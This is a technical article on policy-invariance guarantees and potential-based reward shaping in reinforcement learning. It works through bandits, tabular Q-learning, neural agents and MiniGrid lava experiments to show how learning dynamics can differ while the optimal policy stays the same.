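# Policy-invariance guarantees and what finitely trained agents learn

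## What policy-invariance guarantees promise

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Engineers usually modify the reward they first wrote, adding hints that speed up learning, penalties that hold a language model close to its starting point, or rules that let an operator interrupt a robot. Some of these changes come with a *policy-invariance guarantee*, which is a proof that a change to the reward, the loss or the training procedure preserves either the set of best policies (rules for choosing actions) or the policy that the learner approaches after unlimited training.

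Real agents stop training long before that limit, and most use neural networks that cannot represent every policy. How much a guarantee implies about such an agent depends a good deal on what the proof holds fixed.

### The setting

The usual model of an agent's task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move between states, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and the chosen action. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses an MDP with three states in a row. The action "forward" moves the agent one state along, and the step into the last state ends the task and gives a reward of 1. The action "stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent in the first state.

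The *return* is the total reward over a run, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is normally between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes forward twice gets a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and its *value function* gives the expected return from each state under that policy. Its *Q-value* for a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action once and follows the policy from then on. For the policy that always goes forward, the Q-value of "forward" in the first state is 0.9 and the Q-value of "stay" is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Always going forward is the only optimal policy in this task, but many tasks have several.

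In a task this small, the learner can keep one number per state and action in a table. There are far too many possible camera images or sentences for that, so practical systems use *function approximation*, in which a limited set of parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, covers all states. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in small steps that raise the expected return. A common design gives every action a score θ(s, a) and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, π(a|s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient for each score is proportional to the product of how often the agent visits the state, how probable the action already is, and how much better the action is than the policy's average there. The second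 factor causes much of the trouble described below, because an action the policy rarely takes gets only a tiny update, however good it is.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human judgements about which of two responses is better. They then use policy gradient to raise a language model's score under that reward model, minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*.

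### Three things that can stay the same

Suppose a designer swaps one reward for another and reports that the policy is unaffected. That could mean any of the following:

1. *Same optima*: the two rewards have the same set of optimal policies.
2. *Same ranking*: for any two policies, both rewards agree on which is better.
3. *Same learning*: from the same starting parameters and the same random draws, the learner passes through the same sequence of policies under both rewards. This sequence is what researchers call the learning dynamics.

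Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish rewards that have the same optimal policies from rewards that rank all policies the same way. They note that the same ranking implies the same optimal policies. The reverse does not hold, as the three-state task shows. Always going forward is worth 0.9 from the first state. Going forward and then choosing "stay" in the middle state sends the agent round in a loop worth about −0.47, and never leaving the first state is worth −1. If the penalty for "stay" in the middle state rises from 0.1 to 1, always going forward is still the only optimal policy, but the loop drops to about −4.7 and is now worse than never leaving. The change therefore affects a learner that settles for the second-best policy but not one that reaches the optimum.

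Skalse and Abate also work out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the whole ranking of policies. These changes combine three operations, in any order: multiplying the reward by a positive constant, moving reward among an action's possible next states without altering the action's expected reward, and potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some scoring Φ of the states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had already proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A larger set of changes preserves the optimal policies but not necessarily the rest of the ranking.

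Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies, not just the top, because practical algorithms often have no guarantee of finding a global optimum. This is sensible advice, but preserving the order does not guarantee the same learning either.

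### A two-armed bandit

A *bandit* is an MDP with a single state, in which the agent picks one of several arms and collects that arm's reward. This example has two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a softmax policy that picks the better arm with probability p. It assumes exact gradient flow, meaning that the learner takes infinitely small steps along the true gradient, computed without noise from both arms' actual rewards.

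For a bandit, the gradient that Mei and colleagues give says that each score changes at the rate π(a) × (r(a) − average reward). The average reward is p. So the better arm's score rises at the rate p(1 − p), the worse arm's score falls at the same rate, and the difference between them grows at 2p(1 − p). Under softmax, p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of that difference. Multiplying the two rates gives

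dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

The right-hand side is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so p climbs towards 1 from any such start. As convergence guarantees go, this is about as clean as they come. The speed is another matter. Integrating the equation gives the time that the policy needs to get from p₀ to one half:

T = ½ [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)].

This comes to 54 for p₀ = 0.01 and 506 for p₀ = 0.001. The term 1/p₀ dominates when p₀ is small, so starting with a p₀ ten times smaller takes roughly ten times as long.

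| Starting p | Reward gap between the arms | Time to reach p = 0.5 | p at time 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 54 | 0.988 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 506 | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 541 | 0.0124 |

The top two rows have the same objective, algorithm and single optimum. At time 100, one agent picks the better arm 99 times in 100 and the other picks it about once in 800. The bottom row uses the favourable start, but the designer has divided both rewards by ten. This change preserves the optimum and the ranking of every policy, but at time 100 this agent also picks the wrong arm nearly always.

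A learning rate ten times larger undoes the effect of dividing the rewards by ten, but Razin and colleagues have a version that rescaling does not undo. They took a reward that stood in for human judgement, squeezed the differences between responses while keeping their order, and brought all the reward models in the comparison to a common scale. Ranking every pair of responses correctly, as the squeezed reward does, is a weaker condition than giving the same ranking of policies, but it does settle which response to a prompt is best. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, for six passes over the data. Under the squeezed reward, performance on the true reward rose significantly more slowly than under learned reward models that ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the model's own responses correctly. They explain this with a theorem showing that if a reward barely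 separates the responses the model is likely to give, the gradient nearly vanishes, and the time needed for any fixed improvement grows at least like the reward variance to the power −⅓.

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that does preserve the ranking of policies. It uses the known solution of a trading game as the potential for shaping, which makes the hint very well informed, and compares five pairs of networks trained with and without shaping from identical initial weights and on identical market paths. Shaping raised the standard deviation of the per-step reward by about 75 per cent, which shows that the learner was working from a different signal. Mean payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, so five pairs are too few to tell whether shaping helped.

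### Between the proof and the trained agent

A proof about optimal policies does not show which policy a trained agent will learn, for four reasons: training may take too few steps, the agent may be unable to represent an optimal policy, it may explore too little, or there may be several optimal policies that the objective ranks equally.

Too few steps can leave a policy far from optimal on the bandit, and larger problems are worse. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on three arms worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from two similar policies that both put 94 per cent on the worst arm. The run that began with 5 per cent on the best arm and 1 per cent on the second was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two percentages were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best arm and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds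 for Bandits* (2024) proves convergence for learners that see only the rewards they sample, but finds the same sensitivity to the starting policy and the same plateaus.

In tasks with many states, convergence can take impractically long. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built an MDP with at most three actions per state and gave the learner exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. The main states form a chain, and the time each one needs is roughly the time taken by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. This growth compounds along the chain, so the number of iterations is at least of order |S| raised to the power 2^(c/(1−γ)), where |S| is the number of states and c is a constant. Earlier work had correctly proved that the same algorithm converges on such problems, but that guarantee is of no use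 to someone with limited time for training.

Developers also stop training early on purpose. Razin and colleagues note that RLHF commonly runs for only a few passes over the data, because long optimisation against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers the true reward. In such a pipeline, developers do not intend to reach the optimum of the training objective.

Limited representation is a different obstacle, because even unlimited training may not overcome it. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes each arm of a bandit by two features and lets the policy depend on the arms only through those features. In one example with arms worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, exact gradient ascent from some starting points reaches a plateau worth 8 and never leaves it. The parameters can approximate the best policy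 arbitrarily closely, but every path to it from that plateau first lowers the expected reward. Features that represent the rewards more accurately do not necessarily solve this. In another example the features reproduce the rewards with zero error, yet training still fails from some starting points. In a third, the error exceeds any possible difference in reward, and training succeeds from every starting point.

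The learner in the exact-gradient calculation knew both rewards, so it did not need to explore. Suppose instead that it sees only the rewards of the arms it pulls, starts at p = 0.001, and uses the simplest policy gradient. Pulling the worse arm gives no reward and leaves the parameters unchanged, so in about nine runs out of ten the agent goes 100 pulls without trying the better arm. Language models trained on a check of the final answer face a similar difficulty when a problem takes many steps. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified transformer that the gradient at the start of training is exponentially flat beyond a critical problem length. A training set that runs smoothly from easy to hard avoids this, because success on shorter problems makes slightly longer ones learnable. With large jumps in difficulty,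 reward plateaus for a long time and then rises sharply. A policy that solves every problem would be optimal for either training set, but a learner on a fixed budget may reach it with only one of them.

The remaining gap is that several policies can tie for optimal. When a reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, as in the training that *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses, every mixture of correct answers gets the same reward. Which optimum the learner reaches then depends on its starting point, the algorithm and chance.

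### Claims about a deployed system

A safety claim about a deployed system is about the particular policy it had when training stopped. If the worse arm of the bandit stood for an unsafe action, the agent that started at p = 0.001 would take that action in more than 99.8 per cent of its choices at time 100, even though the optimal policy provably never takes it. Agents also act while they learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, report that a simulated agent died in lava more than twice as often early in training under a shaping reward that provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

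None of this makes the proofs idle. They rule out objectives whose optimum is itself bad, or more exactly they rule out that a modification has turned a good optimum into a bad one. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of hand-made hints to rewards that were not potential-based. The same protection matters more when a language model supplies the hints. Hounwanou and colleagues prove that a language model's progress scores, used as a potential, can be arbitrarily wrong at individual states without altering the optimal policies, and they checked this in the three-state task with potentials up to 20 times the size of the base reward. Systems in which a language model writes the reward code freely have no such protection. Hounwanou and colleagues are clear about the limits of their result, which they call "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement": a bad potential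 can still slow learning without bound or steer exploration away from where it is useful. (Their own training runs had the shaping switched off, so they offer no evidence on how often that happens.)

This protection is worth having because better training makes a bad optimum more harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a capable enough agent that maximises a fixed reward on outcomes produces a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour would have been safe. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it will struggle to get a single change accepted, so it needs competence to do real damage. In the paper's model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe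 and still produces useful results, so falling short of an optimum sometimes keeps a system safe. An invariance proof cannot help with a reward that was bad to begin with, because it only guarantees that the optimum stays the same.

A guarantee about the policy that training actually reaches needs assumptions that a proof about optimal policies leaves out. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) attempt such a guarantee for a system that only estimates the probability of statements. They treat safety in the limit as only a baseline, because training might pass through dangerous predictors on its way to a safe one. Their main theorem instead bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. The bound requires assuming that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could start from, and that nothing in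 the training process favours them. Both assumptions concern the learning dynamics and the starting point.

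## Reward shaping in tabular learning

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task so that an agent gets useful feedback before it first reaches the goal. In early attempts, these rewards sometimes taught the agent the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal and gave it no penalty for heading away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on part of every lap.

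Lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this. The two steps then total −2, as they did without the bonus, so the agent gains nothing by turning round.

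### The theorem and its proof

The repair is an instance of potential-based shaping, where the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here γ is 1, and Φ(s), the *potential* of a state, goes up by 3 with each step forward. Ng and colleagues proved that such rewards leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse. If an extra reward does not have this form for any Φ, then in some tasks it leads to a suboptimal policy.

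A reward change that is not potential-based can still preserve the optimal policy of a particular task. For example, raising the penalty for "stay" in the middle state of the three-state task did not change the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues characterise the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. The converse means only that the changes in that set that are not potential-based do not preserve optimal policies in every task. However, it applies even when little about the task is unknown. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when invariance has to hold for a much smaller set of transition probabilities.

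The proof that shaping is safe takes one line of algebra. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted shaping rewards along the way add up to

Σ γⁱ [γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with i running from 0 to N − 1.

Every potential in between appears twice with the same discount, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the sum telescopes. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Averaging over all the runs that begin with action a in state s and then follow a given policy gives

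Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the Q-value under the shaped reward. The difference depends on the state but not on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best. The identity holds for every policy, which means that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, by the same margin.

The three-state task shows how little this requires of Φ. With γ = 0.9 again, a misleading Φ could assign 0.5 to the first state, −2 to the middle state (which the agent has to cross) and 0 to the last.

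| Action in the first state | Reward now | Shaped reward now | Q | Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 0 | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| stay | −0.1 | −0.15 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Both Q-values drop by 0.5, so "forward" keeps its lead of 0.19. But the shaped reward for the first step forward is −2.3, and the agent recovers this loss only on the next step, which now earns 3. An agent that has not yet tried the second step has good reason to stay where it is.

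### Where an episode stops

Most training runs stop, and the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) then matters because the agent's actions determine the final state, s_N. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two goals. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent should prefer the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

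Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the shaping reward on the final step. That only moves the problem back one state, since the potential of the second-to-last state is left over. The solution in the 2017 paper is to set the potential to zero for whatever state the run stops in. The last step then cancels all the potential the agent has accumulated, whether the total is positive or negative.

The zero-potential requirement for terminal states also applies to time limits. If training cuts a run off after 250 steps, the state the agent is in counts as terminal for that run and needs a potential of zero, even though the same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it at other times. Skipping this correction is not always harmful. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that in tasks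 about reaching a goal, shaping without the correction still preserves the ranking among all policies that get there within the time limit. For other tasks, they show that the optimal policy stays optimal if the limit is long enough, with the required length depending on how far the second-best policy falls short of the best. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, potentials of at most 100 and a shortfall of 1, their formula gives about 530 steps.

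Potentials may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, observe that the sum still telescopes if each state keeps, for both of its appearances, the potential it had when the agent arrived. The potential does not even need to settle down. In one of their tests, an agent in a maze got a fresh random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a state. In another, the random potentials tended to draw it away from the goal. Over 1,000 episodes, repeated 100 times, both agents learned the shortest route of 41 steps, as did an agent without shaping, though the shaped agents took longer. (Bonuses that fade out over training are a separate matter, because they need not have the potential form at all.)

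With several agents the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the set of *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a two-player game in which one player can choose a safe reward of 5 or a gamble that yields 10 if the players then match actions and −10 if they do not. Without shaping, the agents learned to get the 10 in fewer than one run in ten. With random potentials they got it more often, and they never settled on the −10 outcome, even when the potentials favoured it. The game kept returning to its start, so any shaping reward for entering a high-potential state was always subtracted when the agents left it. Grześ shows that if the game instead stops after two moves and the −10 state keeps a large enough potential, ending there becomes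 a new equilibrium.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If shaping does not affect which policies are best, it is natural to ask what it does affect. For tabular learners, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a complete answer. The proof concerns *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it updates one entry:

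Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the learner corrects in each update.

Now take two learners. The shaped learner starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping rewards. The unshaped learner never receives any, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Feed both the same sequence of steps and write Δ(s, a) for the total change so far in an entry. At the start, Δ is zero for both learners. Suppose that it is still the same for both when they take a step from s to s′. The error for the shaped learner is

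r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, ·) + Δ(s′, ·)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a).

The error for the unshaped learner is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, ·) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, ·)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can be taken out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), so the two expressions are equal. Both learners therefore make the same correction at this step and, by induction, at every later step.

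The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. A rule that chooses actions using only the differences between a state's Q-values therefore produces the same action probabilities from both tables. Nearly all the usual rules are of this kind, including *ε-greedy*, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Under such a rule, the two learners' training runs are statistically identical.

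Potential-based shaping therefore affects only the learning dynamics of such a learner. Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting table if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers its learning rate suitably, which also explains why shaping is harmless in the limit. But any benefit or harm from shaping occurs before the limit, where the invariance theorem gives no guarantee. These effects can be large. Wiewiora cites earlier results that a learner whose values start too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find a goal even once, whereas in deterministic tasks a learner that starts with optimistic values needs only polynomial time.

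Shaping has even less effect on some other learners. Canonaco and colleagues show that in policy gradient methods it is equivalent to subtracting from the Q-values a *baseline*, a quantity that depends only on the state. This changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected value, so shaping would not affect a learner with exact gradients, like the one in the bandit example. Grześ makes a similar point about R-max, which builds a model of the task, treats anything unfamiliar as highly rewarding, and plans within that model. If the potential is zero on unfamiliar states, even a very informative Φ has no effect on where R-max explores.

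The equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training. The unshaped learner's starting values came from the old potential. When the shaped learner enters a state whose potential has since changed, it corrects a single action's value by a different amount. Devlin and Kudenko show that this can temporarily reverse the order of two actions, and that in general no choice of starting values reproduces the effect.

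### The ideal potential on a grid

Ng and colleagues suggested that a good potential Φ would approximate V*, the expected return from each state under an optimal policy. If Φ = V*, the shaped reward is on average zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, which should make learning easy.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a 25×25 grid, where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right and earns a reward only on arrival. When every entry in the table started at −1 or at 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took a good while to stabilise, and starting at 0.01 worked best. (They describe this last value as pessimistic and argue for one just below zero, so the intended value was presumably −0.01.)

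The first update explains the effect of the initial value Q₀. When all the entries equal Q₀, the update moves an entry towards r′ + γQ₀, where r′ is the shaped reward, so the entry rises if r′ is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is smaller. With γ = 0.95, which Müller and Kudenko used in their later grid experiments, Q₀ = 1 gives a threshold of 0.05. Even a perfect move has r′ = 0, so its entry falls and the agent tries another action. If Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05. Near the start of the grid, a step away from the goal has a shaped reward of about −0.009, so its entry rises and the agent repeats the mistake. If Q₀ = 0, a perfect move leaves its entry at exactly 0, tied with all the untried actions. If Q₀ = −0.01, the threshold is −0.0005, and near the start the entries for good moves rise while those for bad moves fall.

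In Wiewiora's terms, these agents behave like unshaped learners whose tables start at V*(s) + Q₀. Even when Q₀ = 0, which makes the initial value of every state correct, the table does not indicate which action is best.

One way round the problem is to adjust the potential instead of the table. Replace Φ with Φ + b/(γ − 1) for some constant b. The shaping reward then becomes

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + (γ − 1) × b/(γ − 1) = F(s, s′) + b,

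so every ordinary step earns an extra b. If r is the reward for an ordinary step, choosing b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r cancels both r and the starting value, and an entry rises on its first update exactly when F is positive. On the same grid, now with a potential based on distance to the goal, Müller and Kudenko tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 for 250,000 steps. With a reward only at the goal, the agent converged when b matched the starting value and failed otherwise. All of these agents had the same optimal policy.

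The shift causes a problem at the end of an episode. A terminal state must keep a potential of zero, so the shift cannot apply there, and the last step earns an extra b/(1 − γ) instead of b. With a reward of −1 per step, a starting value of 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the last step earns an extra 20, whether the agent reached the goal or ran out of time. Some of Müller and Kudenko's runs got stuck because of this, with the agent moving in and out of the square where an earlier episode had timed out. Runs in this setting either succeeded very quickly or did not succeed within the training budget.

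Adding b to every reward without using potentials is equivalent to the potential-based version in a task that never ends. In an episodic task it can change the optimal policy, because the final step no longer compensates for differences in episode length. If the designer adds 1 to every reward in the three-state task, going forward twice is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while staying in the first state forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the agent should never finish. With the potential-based version, the two are worth 10.9 and 9, and finishing is still better.

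A constant shift cannot fix every potential. Müller and Kudenko point out that discounting can turn a small improvement into a penalty. With γ = 0.95 and a current potential of 0.5, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.026 gets a negative shaping reward. They used potentials that grow exponentially, so that the smallest improvement that earns a positive shaping reward does not depend on the current potential.

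### Shaping and the difficulty of exploration

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) contains a result that seems to contradict the common explanation that shaping works by helping agents explore. The paper defines a *myopic exploration gap* for an agent that currently favours a suboptimal policy. The gap is the largest value, over all better policies, of the difference in expected return divided by √c, where c is just large enough that neither the current policy nor the better one takes any action in any state more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. A small gap means that the agent rarely finds evidence that it could do better. The bound on the number of episodes it spends on bad policies grows with 1/gap².

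In tabular learning, this definition depends on the rewards only through the policies' returns. Shaping changes every policy's return from a fixed starting state by the same amount, so it does not change the gap.

In an example from the paper, an agent descends a binary tree with H levels, and only one leaf gives a reward. An ε-greedy agent whose current policy is wrong at every turn toward that leaf reaches it with probability (ε/2)^(H−1). For ε = 0.1 and H = 11, 1/gap² is about 10¹³. Suppose shaping then adds a reward of 1 for the correct first turn and −1 for any wrong turn after it. The agent could now act optimally by choosing the highest immediate reward at each turn, yet the gap is the same, which seems paradoxical.

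Dann and colleagues trace the difference to the starting values. If the table starts at 0, the shaped agent finds the optimal policy in a number of episodes of order H/ε. If it starts at −1, the shaped agent needs at least 2^(H−2) episodes. An unshaped agent that starts at 0 also needs exponentially many episodes. By Wiewiora's argument, a shaped agent that starts at 0 is equivalent to an unshaped agent that starts with a value of 1 at every later state on the correct path and 0 everywhere else, so the designer has in effect given it the correct path before training.

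The result is consistent with Müller and Kudenko's experiments because the gap deliberately leaves out starting values, which are all that shaping changes for these learners. Rewards that make exploration easier have to change how policies compare. If every correct turn in the tree earns 1/H, the optimal policy stays the same but 1/gap² drops to about 2,400, because one more correct turn now increases the return. However, such rewards come with no general guarantee. In another of the paper's examples, a trail of small rewards leads an agent into the wrong corner of a grid. Following the trail is not optimal, but an ε-greedy agent that has learned to follow it needs exponentially many episodes to discover the goal.

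### When a network replaces the table

The theorem about optimal policies does not depend on how the agent stores its values, so it still holds when a neural network replaces the table. Most of what this section describes about learning applies less directly to neural networks.

A network does not have a separate entry for each state. Part of Wiewiora's algebra still holds if one adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term, because the shaped and unshaped learners then still have equal errors. Training the network beforehand to output Φ is not equivalent, because its weights would start at different values and each later update would spread to other states differently. Wiewiora left open the question of learners with a restricted representation of the state, but suggested that shaping might benefit them because the potential can be a function that the learner itself could not represent.

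Shaping can also hurt learners that use function approximation. A table that can represent Q* can also represent Q* − Φ, but a small network that represents Q* accurately may be unable to represent Q* − Φ if Φ is jagged. Dann and colleagues' theorem that shaping leaves the exploration gap unchanged holds only for tables. Their general definition of the gap also depends on which value functions the learner can represent.

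Starting values are also harder to control in a neural network. Müller and Kudenko repeated their tests with a deep Q-network, the neural version of Q-learning. The initial values usually lay between −1 and 1, depending on the random weights, and values for states the agent had never visited could drift during training. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 per step, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to policies that solved the task reliably. The best was b = 1, which cancels the step penalty. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, positive values of b ruined performance, while zero and negative values beat training without shaping. These tasks are small, but they show that a constant that doesn't affect the optimal policy can determine whether a neural agent learns anything useful in the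 time available. The early lava deaths that Khabibullaev and Dandekar report also come from a neural agent.

Reward shaping is now used in ways that the proofs do not cover. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. This potential changes as the agent trains, and the two potentials in each update come from the same version of the estimate, so Devlin and Kudenko's telescoping argument does not apply. The paper instead proves that a tabular learner converges to values that rank the actions correctly if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 the upper limit is about 0.005. In the paper's tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall setting was close to η = 2. The smallest positive value tested was 0.5, which the proof would cover only for γ below one third.

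A one-step task suggests why this can work anyway. Suppose a single action earns 1 and ends the episode. With η = 2, a learner that replaces its estimate V with 1 − 2V at every update goes through 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on, growing in magnitude without limit. A learner that moves only a tenth of the way toward 1 − 2V each time settles at one third. Neural agents also take small steps, which may partly explain why training did not diverge, but small steps do not guarantee stability. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of rewards that change during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) treats the link between the reward's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

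## Reward shaping in a neural agent that must avoid lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potential-based shaping on a neural agent in a task where a single wrong step can end the episode. They trained 160 agents for 3 million steps each, ten for every combination of task, field of view and bonus, and preregistered their main comparisons. Only the bonus differed within each comparison, and nearly all the bonuses provably preserve the optimal policy. The results therefore show fairly directly how much learning can vary while the optimal policy stays the same.

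### The task and the learner

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing reinforcement learning. The agent starts in one corner of a 9×9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A straight barrier with a single opening crosses the grid, in a new place each episode. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the goal, equal to 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324). It has no memory and sees only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 cells from its own viewpoint.

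The learning algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy gradient method that trains two networks. The *actor* gives the probability of each action, and the *critic* estimates the return from the current situation. The agent collects a batch of 1,024 steps, and PPO compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. Actions that did better than predicted become more likely. Once an action's probability has moved by about 20 per cent, PPO stops rewarding further movement in that direction, which limits how much one batch can change the policy. The agent then discards the batch and collects another.

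The critic's error at each step is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the critic's estimate. PPO judges an action by adding up the errors that follow it, with each error counting 0.94 times as much as the one before. The invariance theorem concerns the total discounted reward over a whole episode, but PPO's updates depend mostly on the next few dozen steps and on how accurate the critic's estimates are.

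Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials. The straight-line potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start. The shortest-path potential instead uses the number of moves along the shortest route around the obstacles. Both begin at −1 and rise towards 0, and both are zero in terminal states, as the theorem requires. They differ near the barrier. If the agent walks along the lava past the opening, its straight-line distance to the goal keeps shrinking, but its shortest path grows because it will have to turn back.

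### Why a step into lava earns a bonus

When the agent is halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, the potential is −0.5. Lava is a terminal state with potential 0, so stepping into it gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. The best step towards the goal shortens the distance by one cell and gives about +0.12. With the shortest-path potential, at the point where it is also −0.5, stepping into lava again gives +0.5 and the best step forward gives only +0.09.

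The theorem still holds. In any episode that ends in lava or at the goal, the discounted shaping rewards add up to exactly 1. An agent that steps into lava immediately receives the remaining shaping reward that a surviving agent would collect on its way to the goal. The two outcomes therefore differ only in the task reward, which the agent receives only at the goal, so stepping into lava is never optimal.

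Whether PPO's updates reflect this depends on the critic. A critic that has fully learned the shaped task outputs V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is now the value without shaping. Its error on the fatal step is then 0.5 − (V(s) + 0.5) = −V(s), the same as without shaping and never positive. But a new critic outputs values near zero, so its error on that step is about +0.5. Standing still at the same spot earns 0.005 per step, which also adds up to 0.5 if it continues forever with γ = 0.99. But PPO's sum discounts later steps more heavily, so while the critic outputs zero, standing still gets only 0.08. Until the critic learns the shaped values, the updates favour the lava over waiting. Initial values in tabular learning have a similar effect.

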